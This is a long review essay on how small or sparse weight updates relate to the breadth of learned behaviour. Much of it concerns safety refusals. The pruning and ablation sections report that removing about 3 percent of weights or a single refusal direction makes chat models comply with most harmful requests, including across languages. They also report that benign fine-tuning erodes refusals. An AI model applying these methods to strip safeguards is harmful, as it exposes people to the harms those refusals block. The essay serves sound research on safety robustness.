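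Their freezing experiment is better evidence of what RL needs. Training only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores gave the worst results. Training a selection of non-principal and small weights, about 70 percent of the total, closely followed the ordinary run and reached similar accuracy. This supports the claim that RL can work without relying on the principal weights.

In a related result on low-rank training, PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from a matrix's principal directions, did not clearly improve on ordinary LoRA in RL and often collapsed early at higher learning rates.

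If rounding explains most of the sparsity, the percentage of unchanged weights mainly reflects how little individual weights moved relative to their size. The sparsity is still real in the model people use, because that model runs on the rounded values, but it doesn't mean that training selected a small set of weights. If Zhu and colleagues are right, RL also makes its larger changes in a stable pattern that comes from the pretrained model. Neither account gives a reason to expect narrow behavior. The changed weights are spread throughout the network, and an update that avoids a matrix's strongest directions can still affect how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

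### The same weights, moved in different directions

If the pretrained model determines where RL makes its changes, separate runs should change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two DPO runs differing only in random seed shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with about 37 percent expected by chance. When two runs differed in seed, dataset and algorithm, 59 percent of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same starting point on different data. In the layers they report, 55 to 60 percent of the weights changed in at least one model of a pair had changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance.

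*Sparsity Curse*, from June 2026, seems to contradict this. Wu and colleagues compared two models trained with RL from the same starting point and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, so you could predict almost nothing about one update's direction from the other's. They conclude that each RL run takes its own "shortcut" through the space of possible weights.

Overlap depends only on which weights changed, while orthogonality also depends on whether they went up or down and by how much. Wu and colleagues give figures for one pair of 7-billion-weight mathematics models. Training had changed 14.3 percent of the weights in one model and 23.3 percent in the other, so about 3.3 percent would have changed in both by chance. The actual figure was 11.53 percent. But almost half of these shared weights, or 5.60 percent of all weights, had moved in opposite directions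 in the two models.

That doesn't hold for every pair. In a mathematics model and a coding model with 1.5 billion weights each, 18.45 percent of all weights had changed in both, but only 1.92 percent of all weights had moved in opposite directions. About nine in ten of the weights that changed in both models therefore moved in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues also tried merging models by averaging their weights. For the 7-billion-weight RL pair, accuracy on a test of competition mathematics fell from an average of 76.3 percent before merging to 63.0 percent after. For a pair of SFT models, it rose from an average of 58.5 to 71.9 percent. That gain may have come from undoing damage caused by fine-tuning, since one of the SFT models had scored 45.5 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for the model it started from. Merging smaller SFT models lowered accuracy on the same test from 49.0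 to 45.3 percent.

A "shortcut" in this sense also differs from the superficial cue that a narrow behavior might depend on. Wu and colleagues infer the shortcuts from the updates and the models' internal activations, and they did not test whether two RL models respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Two runs could learn the same rule in different ways, and part of the disagreement could be noise from the answers each model happened to sample. Their results do suggest that changing the weights easily disrupts what an RL run learned, which is a form of fragility.

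### Does the sparser method give narrower behavior?

Studies have tended to find that RL generalizes better than SFT, the opposite of what we would expect if sparse updates produced narrow behaviors. Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies in which RL-trained models often did better than SFT models outside the training distribution, including *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Mukherjee and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that RL better preserves what a model could already do, and suggest that changing fewer weights may be the reason.

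That suggestion implies that sparsity helps generalization, whereas the inference from small to narrow implies that it hurts. Comparing ordinary RL with ordinary SFT can't settle which is right, because the two methods differ in much more than sparsity. In particular, RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT usually trains it on answers from elsewhere. Training on a model's own answers also makes an SFT update sparse, as the Qwen example showed, so it could cause both the sparsity and the better generalization.

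Shenfeld and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing whether the size or sparsity of an update predicts its effects on other tasks. Their experiments measured forgetting, which doesn't directly show how widely a new behavior spreads. A model can keep all its old abilities because the new behavior stayed narrow, or because it spread widely without interfering with them.

They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and scored them on unrelated tests. As RL improved the new skill, the unrelated scores stayed nearly flat. SFT reached similar skill levels only with substantial losses on the unrelated tests, and these losses were largest when the new skill was mathematics.

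Neither the size of the weight change nor its sparsity consistently predicted how much a model forgot. A better predictor was the change in the model's outputs on the new task, measured by the KL divergence. For a prompt x, with π₀ the original model and π the trained one, this is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · ln( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

where the sum runs over possible answers y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as the trained model abandons answers that the original favored. Averaged over prompts from the new task, it accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

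To test whether RL itself mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller version of the problem. They trained a simple network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many ways to be fully accurate. The network forgot more about clothing after SFT with arbitrary correct labels than after RL, but it forgot the least after SFT with the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence. In another test, SFT on data from an RL-trained model reproduced RL's balance of learning and forgetting. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers used in training, which SFT can also use.

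*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the point about data, reporting that SFT on answers produced during RL causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT. It gives weaker support to KL divergence as the explanation. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. The researchers estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so measurement error could explain some of the weak correlation, but the relationship is evidently looser than the experiment with digits suggests.

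Researchers also disagree about which feature of RL helps. Shenfeld and colleagues note that Lai and colleagues (2025) credit learning from wrong answers, which ordinary SFT never uses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this separately from training on the model's own answers, and only training on the model's own answers consistently kept the KL divergence low.

Neither a sparse weight update nor a small change in outputs shows that the change in behavior is narrow. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared RL-trained models with their starting models token by token and found almost no difference at most positions. The researchers then let a starting model write solutions to competition mathematics problems and replaced some of its tokens with the RL model's choices. Replacing 5 to 30 percent of them was enough to match the RL model's accuracy. The most efficient rule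 replaced the tokens that RL had made less probable, and needed only about 10 percent. Replacing tokens at random improved accuracy much more slowly. A change in outputs can therefore be small on average and still account for most of what the model learned from RL.

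## Reading pruning and ablation results

The best-known evidence that refusal depends on a small part of a model comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They removed about 3 percent of a chat model's weights, and it then refused almost none of the harmful requests they tried. Experiments like this remove part of a finished model to see what stops working, rather than counting the weights that training changed. Removing weights is called pruning. Ablation is broader and also covers removing part of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

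### Separating safety from general ability

Whether a model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, it has to parse the sentence, work out what the person wants and write a grammatical reply. Damaging the weights it uses for these steps would stop it from refusing properly, but it would also stop it from answering harmless requests properly. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that matter for safety but not for general ability.

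They scored each weight by how much the model's refusals depended on it, and separately by how much the model's answers to ordinary instructions did. They then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They did something similar with ranks, looking for directions in each layer's output that mattered for refusals and lay outside the directions that mattered for ordinary answers.

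Wei and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama-2, which date from 2023. They used 420 short harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection to find the weights and another 100 to test the effect of removing those weights. They counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of the standard refusal phrases on a list. They measured general ability as average accuracy on six standard tests of reading, common sense and elementary science, on which the intact 7-billion-weight model scored 58 percent.

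Removing less than 3 percent of a model's weights raised its compliance from about zero to over 90 percent, while accuracy stayed above 50 percent. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, or about 2.5 percent, also disabled most refusals. In one such case, the model kept 58 percent accuracy and complied with 71 percent of requests in ordinary use and over 90 percent under two known types of attack.

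A drop in accuracy from 58 to 50 percent can be a larger loss of ability than it sounds. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that general ability also depends on, accuracy fell to about 35 percent. If a broken model scores roughly that, a drop to 50 percent is about a third of the way from the original model to a broken one. Removing only the most safety-relevant rank lowered accuracy to 38 percent. So the parts that refusals depend on most are parts the model also needs for its general ability.

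### What the 3 percent counts

Setting a weight to zero removes the value it had from pretraining along with any later change. A weight can matter for refusals because pretraining gave it a useful value, even if safety training hardly changed it. The 3 percent therefore doesn't measure the size of the update from safety training.

The figure also leaves out every weight that safety shares with general ability. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) sorted neurons and channels, which are groups of weights that act together, by whether pruning them harmed safety, general ability, both or neither. They estimated that 1.3 percent of these groups in the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model served only safety, while about 70 percent served both.

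In a model of this size, 3 percent is roughly 200 million weights, almost 70 times as many parameters as a rank-1 LoRA trains on a similar model. That many weights could store a very complicated rule or a long list of memorized cases.

The effect of removing the safety-only units depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Llama-2's compliance rose from 18 to 84 percent without a system prompt but only from 3 to 19 percent with one, so most refusals with a system prompt did not depend on those units. Llama-3 8B was easier to disrupt. Removing 1.4 percent of its units raised compliance from 2 to 80 percent even with the system prompt. General accuracy fell by 1.3 points in Llama-2 and 3.6 in Llama-3.

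Li and Kim call safety alignment superficial because they think it teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few stock refusals. A model could make this simple choice for every request it receives, so the behavior could be broad even if their hypothesis is correct.

### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If safety depended only on a small region, freezing that region should protect it during later training. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusals by accident. With nothing frozen, compliance rose to 53 percent after training on 10 examples and 94 percent after 100. With the top-scoring 48 percent of weights frozen, compliance was 34 percent after 10 examples but still 94 percent after 100. Even with 67 percent frozen, it reached 89 percent after 100 examples. Wei and colleagues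 suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the old safety mechanism.

Li and Kim had more success. They froze the safety-only units and the most important shared ones, about 7.5 percent of the total, and fine-tuned Llama-2 on similar harmless data. They tested the model on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The share of highly harmful replies rose from 0.3 to 7.2 percent, compared with 16.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

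Li and Kim's fine-tuning did far less damage than Wei and colleagues', so the two results conflict less than they seem to. It raised Llama-2's compliance on AdvBench to only 5.3 percent, compared with 94 percent for Wei and colleagues. With Llama-3, fine-tuning on a different harmless dataset raised compliance from 1.5 to 61.2 percent, and freezing safety-critical units lowered that only to 51.4 percent. Freezing seems to slow the loss of safety when fine-tuning weakens it only mildly. Neither experiment tested whether refusals extend to unfamiliar requests, so both are evidence about how fragile refusals are.

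### The dispute over safety subspaces

*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest challenge to the idea of a separate safety region. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations. Several proposed defenses assume that safety occupies a subspace of the weights, which developers could protect or filter harmful changes out of. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

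Researchers subtracted each base model from its chat version and found the strongest directions in the difference. They then fine-tuned the chat model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each new update that lay within those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, the two kinds of training should have interacted with them differently.

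The strongest directions captured no more of either update than randomly chosen directions did. The part they captured had more effect than a random part of equal size, but this was true of both mathematical skill and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model.

They also trained on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, this raised mathematics accuracy from 61 to 73 percent and the average harmfulness of replies to AdvBench requests from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. When they kept only the part of the update within the strongest half of the directions, both increases were smaller, with scores of 65 percent and 1.69. Removing the strongest directions instead also lowered both accuracy and harmfulness.

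In a third comparison, the updates from mathematics training and harmful training overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed alignment update. In a fourth, the activations produced by two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those produced by mathematics prompts.

This is good evidence against defenses that filter updates using the difference between a base and a chat model, but weaker evidence that no small safety mechanism exists. That difference includes everything post-training taught, such as following instructions and formatting answers, so safety may have little influence on the difference's strongest directions. Comparing subspaces with many dimensions can also miss a single very important direction. In the Qwen example, the harmfulness scores moved only about half a point, so a selective effect would be hard to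 detect.

Ponkshe and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, who also found that the weights most important for safety were important for general ability. Wei and colleagues found a separate safety region only by excluding the weights that were important for both, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test that region.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that the difference between base and chat models does contain something specific to safety. They measured how far they could move a model's weights before it became unsafe, both along the alignment direction, which runs from the base model to the chat model, and along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The table shows these distances.

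| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The paper calls the safe area a "narrow safety basin", where "narrow" describes a region of possible weights. The finding is therefore about how easily changes to the weights remove safety, not how broadly the model's behavior changes. The size of the ratio is not very surprising, because the harmful direction is constructed to remove safety.

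Yang and colleagues used the result to design a defense that penalizes movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. With 1,000 training examples, 10 percent of them harmful, 4.0 percent of replies were unsafe with the penalty and 17.6 percent without it. Accuracy on the task, sorting news articles, was 84.3 percent either way. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not help.

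They take this contrast as support for the basin, but it may partly come from the size of the updates. Harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so penalizing the perpendicular part restrains nearly the whole update, while penalizing the parallel part restrains almost nothing. A fair test would compare penalties that leave updates of equal length, much as Chen and colleagues moved weights by matched distances. The apparent conflict with Ponkshe and colleagues is also partly a matter of definition, since moving along a single line is different from moving anywhere within a subspace of many directions.

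### A single direction for refusal

Some of the clearest evidence of a compact safety mechanism comes from activations. Many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, and moving the activations along one of these directions strengthens or weakens the concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models complied with most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

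Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful requests from four collections to find the direction, and another 32 to choose among candidates. They tested removing it on 100 requests from JailbreakBench and 159 from HarmBench, and checked that none of these had been used to find the direction. This is a wider test than Wei and colleagues ran, though all the prompts were in English and most were direct requests for harmful help.

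The direction did not account for every refusal. With it removed, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6 percent with the default one. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to roughly 75 to 84 percent of requests with or without a system prompt. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording alone did not explain the difference. Li and Kim saw a similar gap when they pruned neurons in the same 7-billion-weight model, which makes it more likely that the system prompt lets Llama-2 refuse through another mechanism.

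Removing the direction from the activations is equivalent to making a rank-1 change to certain weight matrices. That change altered the model's response to requests on many subjects that weren't used to find the direction. But the researchers constructed this update directly, so it doesn't show what kind of low-rank update ordinary training would produce.

### Refusal in other languages

Translating a request changes nearly all of its wording but keeps its meaning, so it is a useful test of how broad a behavior is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They tested 572 harmful requests in each language.

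The intact models refused most requests in most of the languages. Gemma-2 9B complied with 0.4 percent of requests in English, 1.4 percent in German, 4.5 percent in Thai and 7.9 percent in Korean. Removing a direction found using only English prompts greatly increased compliance in every language where the model had been refusing, which would not happen if the direction were a cue tied to English wording. Removing directions found using German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked, raising compliance to near or above 90 percent in the three models tested.

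Yoruba was an exception even when the models were intact. The same Gemma model complied with 56.6 percent of requests in Yoruba, and Llama-3.1 8B with 82.9 percent. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but that the models often failed to separate harmful from harmless requests in languages other than English.

Since Yoruba was the only language with such weak refusals, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. Before any intervention, it complied with 4.9 percent of requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Rates that high leave little room for a further rise, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

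Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99 percent (Δ ≈ 0.99). Removing directions found from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had almost no effect on refusals in either language, or even reduced compliance. Ivanova concludes that the direction works in other languages only when it comes from a language in which the model already refuses fairly reliably.

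Her broader claim, that directions from the weakest languages fail everywhere, seems too strong. The model almost never refuses in Tajik, yet removing the Tajik direction raised compliance to 72 percent in Belarusian and 33 percent in English (a Δ of about 0.63 and 0.30 by the same formula). The Tajik direction therefore partly controlled refusal in those two languages.

Adding the English direction lowered harmful compliance from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, even though harmful requests rarely trigger a refusal. Its activations separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian and 0.046 in Bashkir, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap. The problem seems to be that the model has trouble recognizing harm. But adding the direction can also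 make the model refuse harmless requests, and compliance rates alone don't show how well it understood what it was asked.

### Other reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because a question is missing information or asks about a body the model doesn't have. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal and noncompliance in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Identical directions would score 1, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0. The categories were therefore related but distinct, although some of the similarity may arise because most of the directions were calculated against the same set of harmless prompts.

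Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. When Joad and colleagues added directions instead, all 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused and differed mainly in the style of the refusals. They also found that many kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to certain kinds.

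Other work also suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two such results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for recognizing that a request is harmful and for refusing it. Some prompts suppress refusal but leave the recognition of harm intact.

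These findings change our estimate of how compact the mechanism is more than our estimate of how broad it is. A mechanism with several directions still uses only a tiny fraction of the thousands available.

### What removal can show

If a model stops refusing when researchers remove a part, its refusals on those test prompts depended on that part. If the removal was easy, the behavior is fragile. To learn about breadth, one has to test inputs far from those used to find the part, and then compare the model before and after removal. There are three possible results:

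- The intact model doesn't refuse the distant inputs. The behavior is narrow in that respect, and removal adds nothing.
- The intact model refuses them, and removal stops it. The same part governs refusal on both familiar and distant inputs.
- The intact model refuses them, and continues to do so after removal. Its refusals there have some other basis.

The middle result counts against the inference that a small update means a narrow behavior, because a broad behavior depends on a compact part. A study could have found this result only if its test prompts were varied enough to show that the behavior was broad.

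| Study | Prompts used to find the part | Test prompts | What changed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 420 AdvBench requests | 100 other AdvBench requests | the specific request |
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful requests from four collections | JailbreakBench and HarmBench | the request, and partly the collection |
| Wang and colleagues | harmful requests in one language | requests in 14 languages | language |
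| Ivanova | harmful requests in one of four languages | requests in all four | language, including two with very weak refusals |
| Joad and colleagues | one category of refusal | other categories of refusal | the reason for refusing |

Wei and colleagues' test can't distinguish a broad rule from a narrow one, because removing the weights behind either would stop it from working on new AdvBench requests. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured harmfulness on AdvBench, so their results have the same limit. Li and Kim's tests on two collections of harmful requests are only slightly more informative. The experiments across languages are much more informative, because refusal was present in most languages before the intervention and removing one direction eliminated nearly all of it.

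Even so, the researchers tested finished models and did not control their training. Developers may have included refusals in many of the same languages, in which case some of the breadth came directly from the training data. The experiments do show that a very small part of a model can control refusal across languages and subjects. None of the removal tests in the table used long conversations or tasks in which a model acts through software tools, so they provide little evidence about refusal in those settings.

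Someone might reply that if a rule is easy to remove, it must be superficial. If refusal were part of how the model understands requests, the argument goes, it would be hard to remove without damaging that understanding. Because refusal can be removed without that damage, it must have been added at the end, and so it likely responds to a prompt's surface features.

The reply is right that a clean removal shows that general ability doesn't depend on the missing part, but this doesn't mean the part responds only to surface features. A model could use its full understanding of a request to decide whether it is harmful, then pass the result through one direction. Removing that direction would stop the refusals and leave the understanding intact. This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognition and refusal are separate, and the fact that directions carry over between languages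 with different scripts.

A surface rule could be just as easy to remove, so ease of removal can't show whether refusal is a surface rule. Better evidence would be an intact model refusing a request in one form but granting it in another form that it understands equally well. The high compliance in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik could be such evidence, but only if the model understands the requests in those languages.

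## Training with a deliberately small update

To find out how small an update can teach a behavior, researchers limit the update before training and see what the model can still learn. Pruning and ablation can't show this.

### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers an optimizer needs to control to solve a problem. Their toy example is a list of 1,000 numbers in which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the list can change and still be a solution, so the problem's intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) builds a general definition on this subtraction, the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

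Nobody can count the constraints on a neural network this way, so Li and colleagues estimated the number by experiment. They froze the starting weights θ₀, drew a random matrix P, and trained only a short list of numbers v:

θ = θ₀ + Pv

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" then added entries to v, the list of trained numbers, until the network reached 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary training. It called the number of entries needed the intrinsic dimension. For a network with 199,210 weights that recognized handwritten digits, this was about 750. Across 20 networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights mostly added more ways to reach a solution.

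Those networks started from random weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but training only 207 numbers was enough to reach 90 percent of its full fine-tuning score at recognizing paraphrases. Reaching the same threshold at recognizing duplicate questions took 774.

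Reaching 90 percent of full fine-tuning's score is easier than reaching 90 percent of its improvement over guessing. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gets about half right. If full fine-tuning reached 90 percent accuracy, the threshold would be 81 percent, which requires 31 of the 40 points that full fine-tuning gained over guessing.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also investigated why the intrinsic dimension is so low. They pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pretraining. It kept falling, although pretraining never used those tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer trained numbers. The researchers conclude that pretraining compresses tasks, so the more of a skill the model already has, the less fine-tuning needs to specify. On this view, a tiny update can be enough for a complicated skill.

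They found that lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on held-out examples and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But the accuracy comparison used checkpoints from one pretraining run, so longer pretraining could have caused both the lower dimension and the higher accuracy. The held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so accuracy on them measures generalization to new questions of a familiar type.

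Because P is random, training the 207 numbers changes weights throughout the model, so the update is far from sparse despite its tiny parameter count. LoRA, which drew on this work, instead limits the rank of the update and learns the directions during training.

### Safety training at rank 1

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to address a practical problem. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and teaching them to refuse harmful requests often makes them worse at reasoning. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning was changing more than it needed to. In a model with 14 billion weights, its updates had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is another way to discount weak directions:

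stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the update. It is close to 1 when one direction dominates.

Researchers fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each training example paired a harmful request with a one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. Rank-1 LoRA in the feedforward layers made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. The models mostly kept their scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, with slight drops for the largest model on programming and the 8-billion-weight model on mathematics.

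Higher ranks didn't help. In the largest model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on the mathematics test and close to the best on the science test. Each feedforward layer in this model has three matrices. Adapting only the up-projection, which expands a token's representation, did about as well as adapting all three, and better on programming. Adapting only layers 17 to 32 of the 48 matched adapting every layer on mathematics and science but did slightly worse on programming. Adapting 16 earlier or later layers instead gave clearly worse results.

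Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, and on BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm. Both are separate from the training data but also test how the model responds when someone asks for something harmful. They left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on the grounds that these call for other defenses. A rank-1 update was therefore enough for refusals to carry over to new harmful requests, which differ only slightly from the training data.

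The comparison with full fine-tuning may also be somewhat unfair, because both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose one-fiftieth of that rate for full fine-tuning, after finding that high rates tended to make models forget what they knew. The two studies used different datasets and models, but some of the safety tax in the first study could come from the learning rate.

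Xue and Mirzasoleiman propose a theory of when low rank protects a model's other abilities. They analyze a simplified linear model in which the old task and the new one use separate input directions. If the allowed rank r is at least the rank r_new that the new task needs, the loss on the old task is at most about

C · (r − r_new) / s

where C is a constant and s is the stable rank of the old task's solution. Spare rank does damage, but less if the old skill is spread over many directions. They expected LoRA to do worse with a model that follows instructions without long reasoning, and found that its advantage disappeared in one with 1.5 billion weights. That model was also much smaller than the others, which could be the real reason. In any case, the theory is about what fine-tuning leaves intact. It doesn't predict how far the new refusals extend.

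### Refusing unfamiliar jailbreaks

Mou and colleagues tested refusals on attacks less similar to the training data. They fine-tuned ordinary chat models, usually with rank-8 LoRA, on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types, each paired with a safe answer. They measured how often attacks from three other collections succeeded. WildJailbreak draws on real conversations with chatbots, SG-Bench combines harmful requests with six jailbreak techniques, and SALAD-Bench covers a wide range of harms. The table gives success rates for attacks and accuracy on two tests of ability, all in percent.

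| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | SALAD-Bench | General knowledge | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.1 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.3 | 10.8 | 24.6 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
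| Llama-3.1-8B | all weights | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 32.6 |

Low-rank training clearly taught the model more than the wording of the training prompts. It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the test attacks were. Some of the SG-Bench techniques are well known, and the training prompts used attacks collected online, so the model may have trained on attacks similar to those in the tests.

Full fine-tuning blocked even more attacks than LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned models also often refused harmless instructions. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these safety tests, so part of full fine-tuning's advantage could be overly broad refusal. The LoRA updates were small only in rank and parameter count. In most layers they had a larger norm than the full updates, possibly because Mou and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA.

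In another experiment, Mou and colleagues divided the 15 types of attack into three groups and trained on them in three rounds. For the Qwen model, attack success rates on WildJailbreak fell from 40.1 percent to 32.6, then 21.7, then 14.6. On SG-Bench they fell from 36.6 percent to 25.0, then 5.1, then 1.7. Training on the first group evidently gave limited protection, which later rounds extended. The greater variety of training data may explain this, but each round also added more examples and another LoRA adapter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effects of these additions.

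Mou and colleagues argue that the models kept their abilities because LoRA puts safety in directions nearly perpendicular to those the model already uses. The similarity between the strongest input directions of the update and those of the original matrix was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But LoRA's input directions start out random, and random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the low overlap may partly be left over from that starting point.

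The measurements of activations are more informative. LoRA shifted the model's activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless instructions, and more on jailbreaks. The LoRA update therefore acted on some difference between the two kinds of prompt that the model could already detect or had learned to.

### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains millions of numbers in a large model. Morris and colleagues went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA:

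W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U and V contain the strongest singular directions of the original matrix W, and Σ contains their strengths. The main experiments used two directions, so each P is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which several weight matrices can share. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one parameter per matrix would make 196. With 13 parameters, each one controls about 15 matrices.

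The TinyLoRA update takes the two input directions to which W already responds most strongly, mixes them, and sends the result along W's two strongest output directions. It can't make the layer respond to an input direction that previously had no effect. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary RL mostly leaves these strong directions unchanged, whereas TinyLoRA restricts RL to them. RL can still succeed under this restriction, so very different updates must be able to produce similar improvements.

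Morris and colleagues trained the Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems, and tested it on held-out problems. RL raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters and to 95 percent with 120. SFT reached only 83 percent with 13 and 84 percent with 120.

The 15-point gain is measured from a baseline of 76 percent, which is hard to interpret because the same model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before any training in another of the paper's experiments. From 88.2 percent, reaching 91 percent is a gain of about 3 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the baselines. A change in the prompt or in how the test extracts the model's final answer could account for it, and then much of the 15-point gain might come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The score listed for the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 is also 76 percent,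 so the two models' scores may have been mixed up.

The other experiment is a better test of how much a small update can do. Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 harder problems, using RL throughout, and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems.

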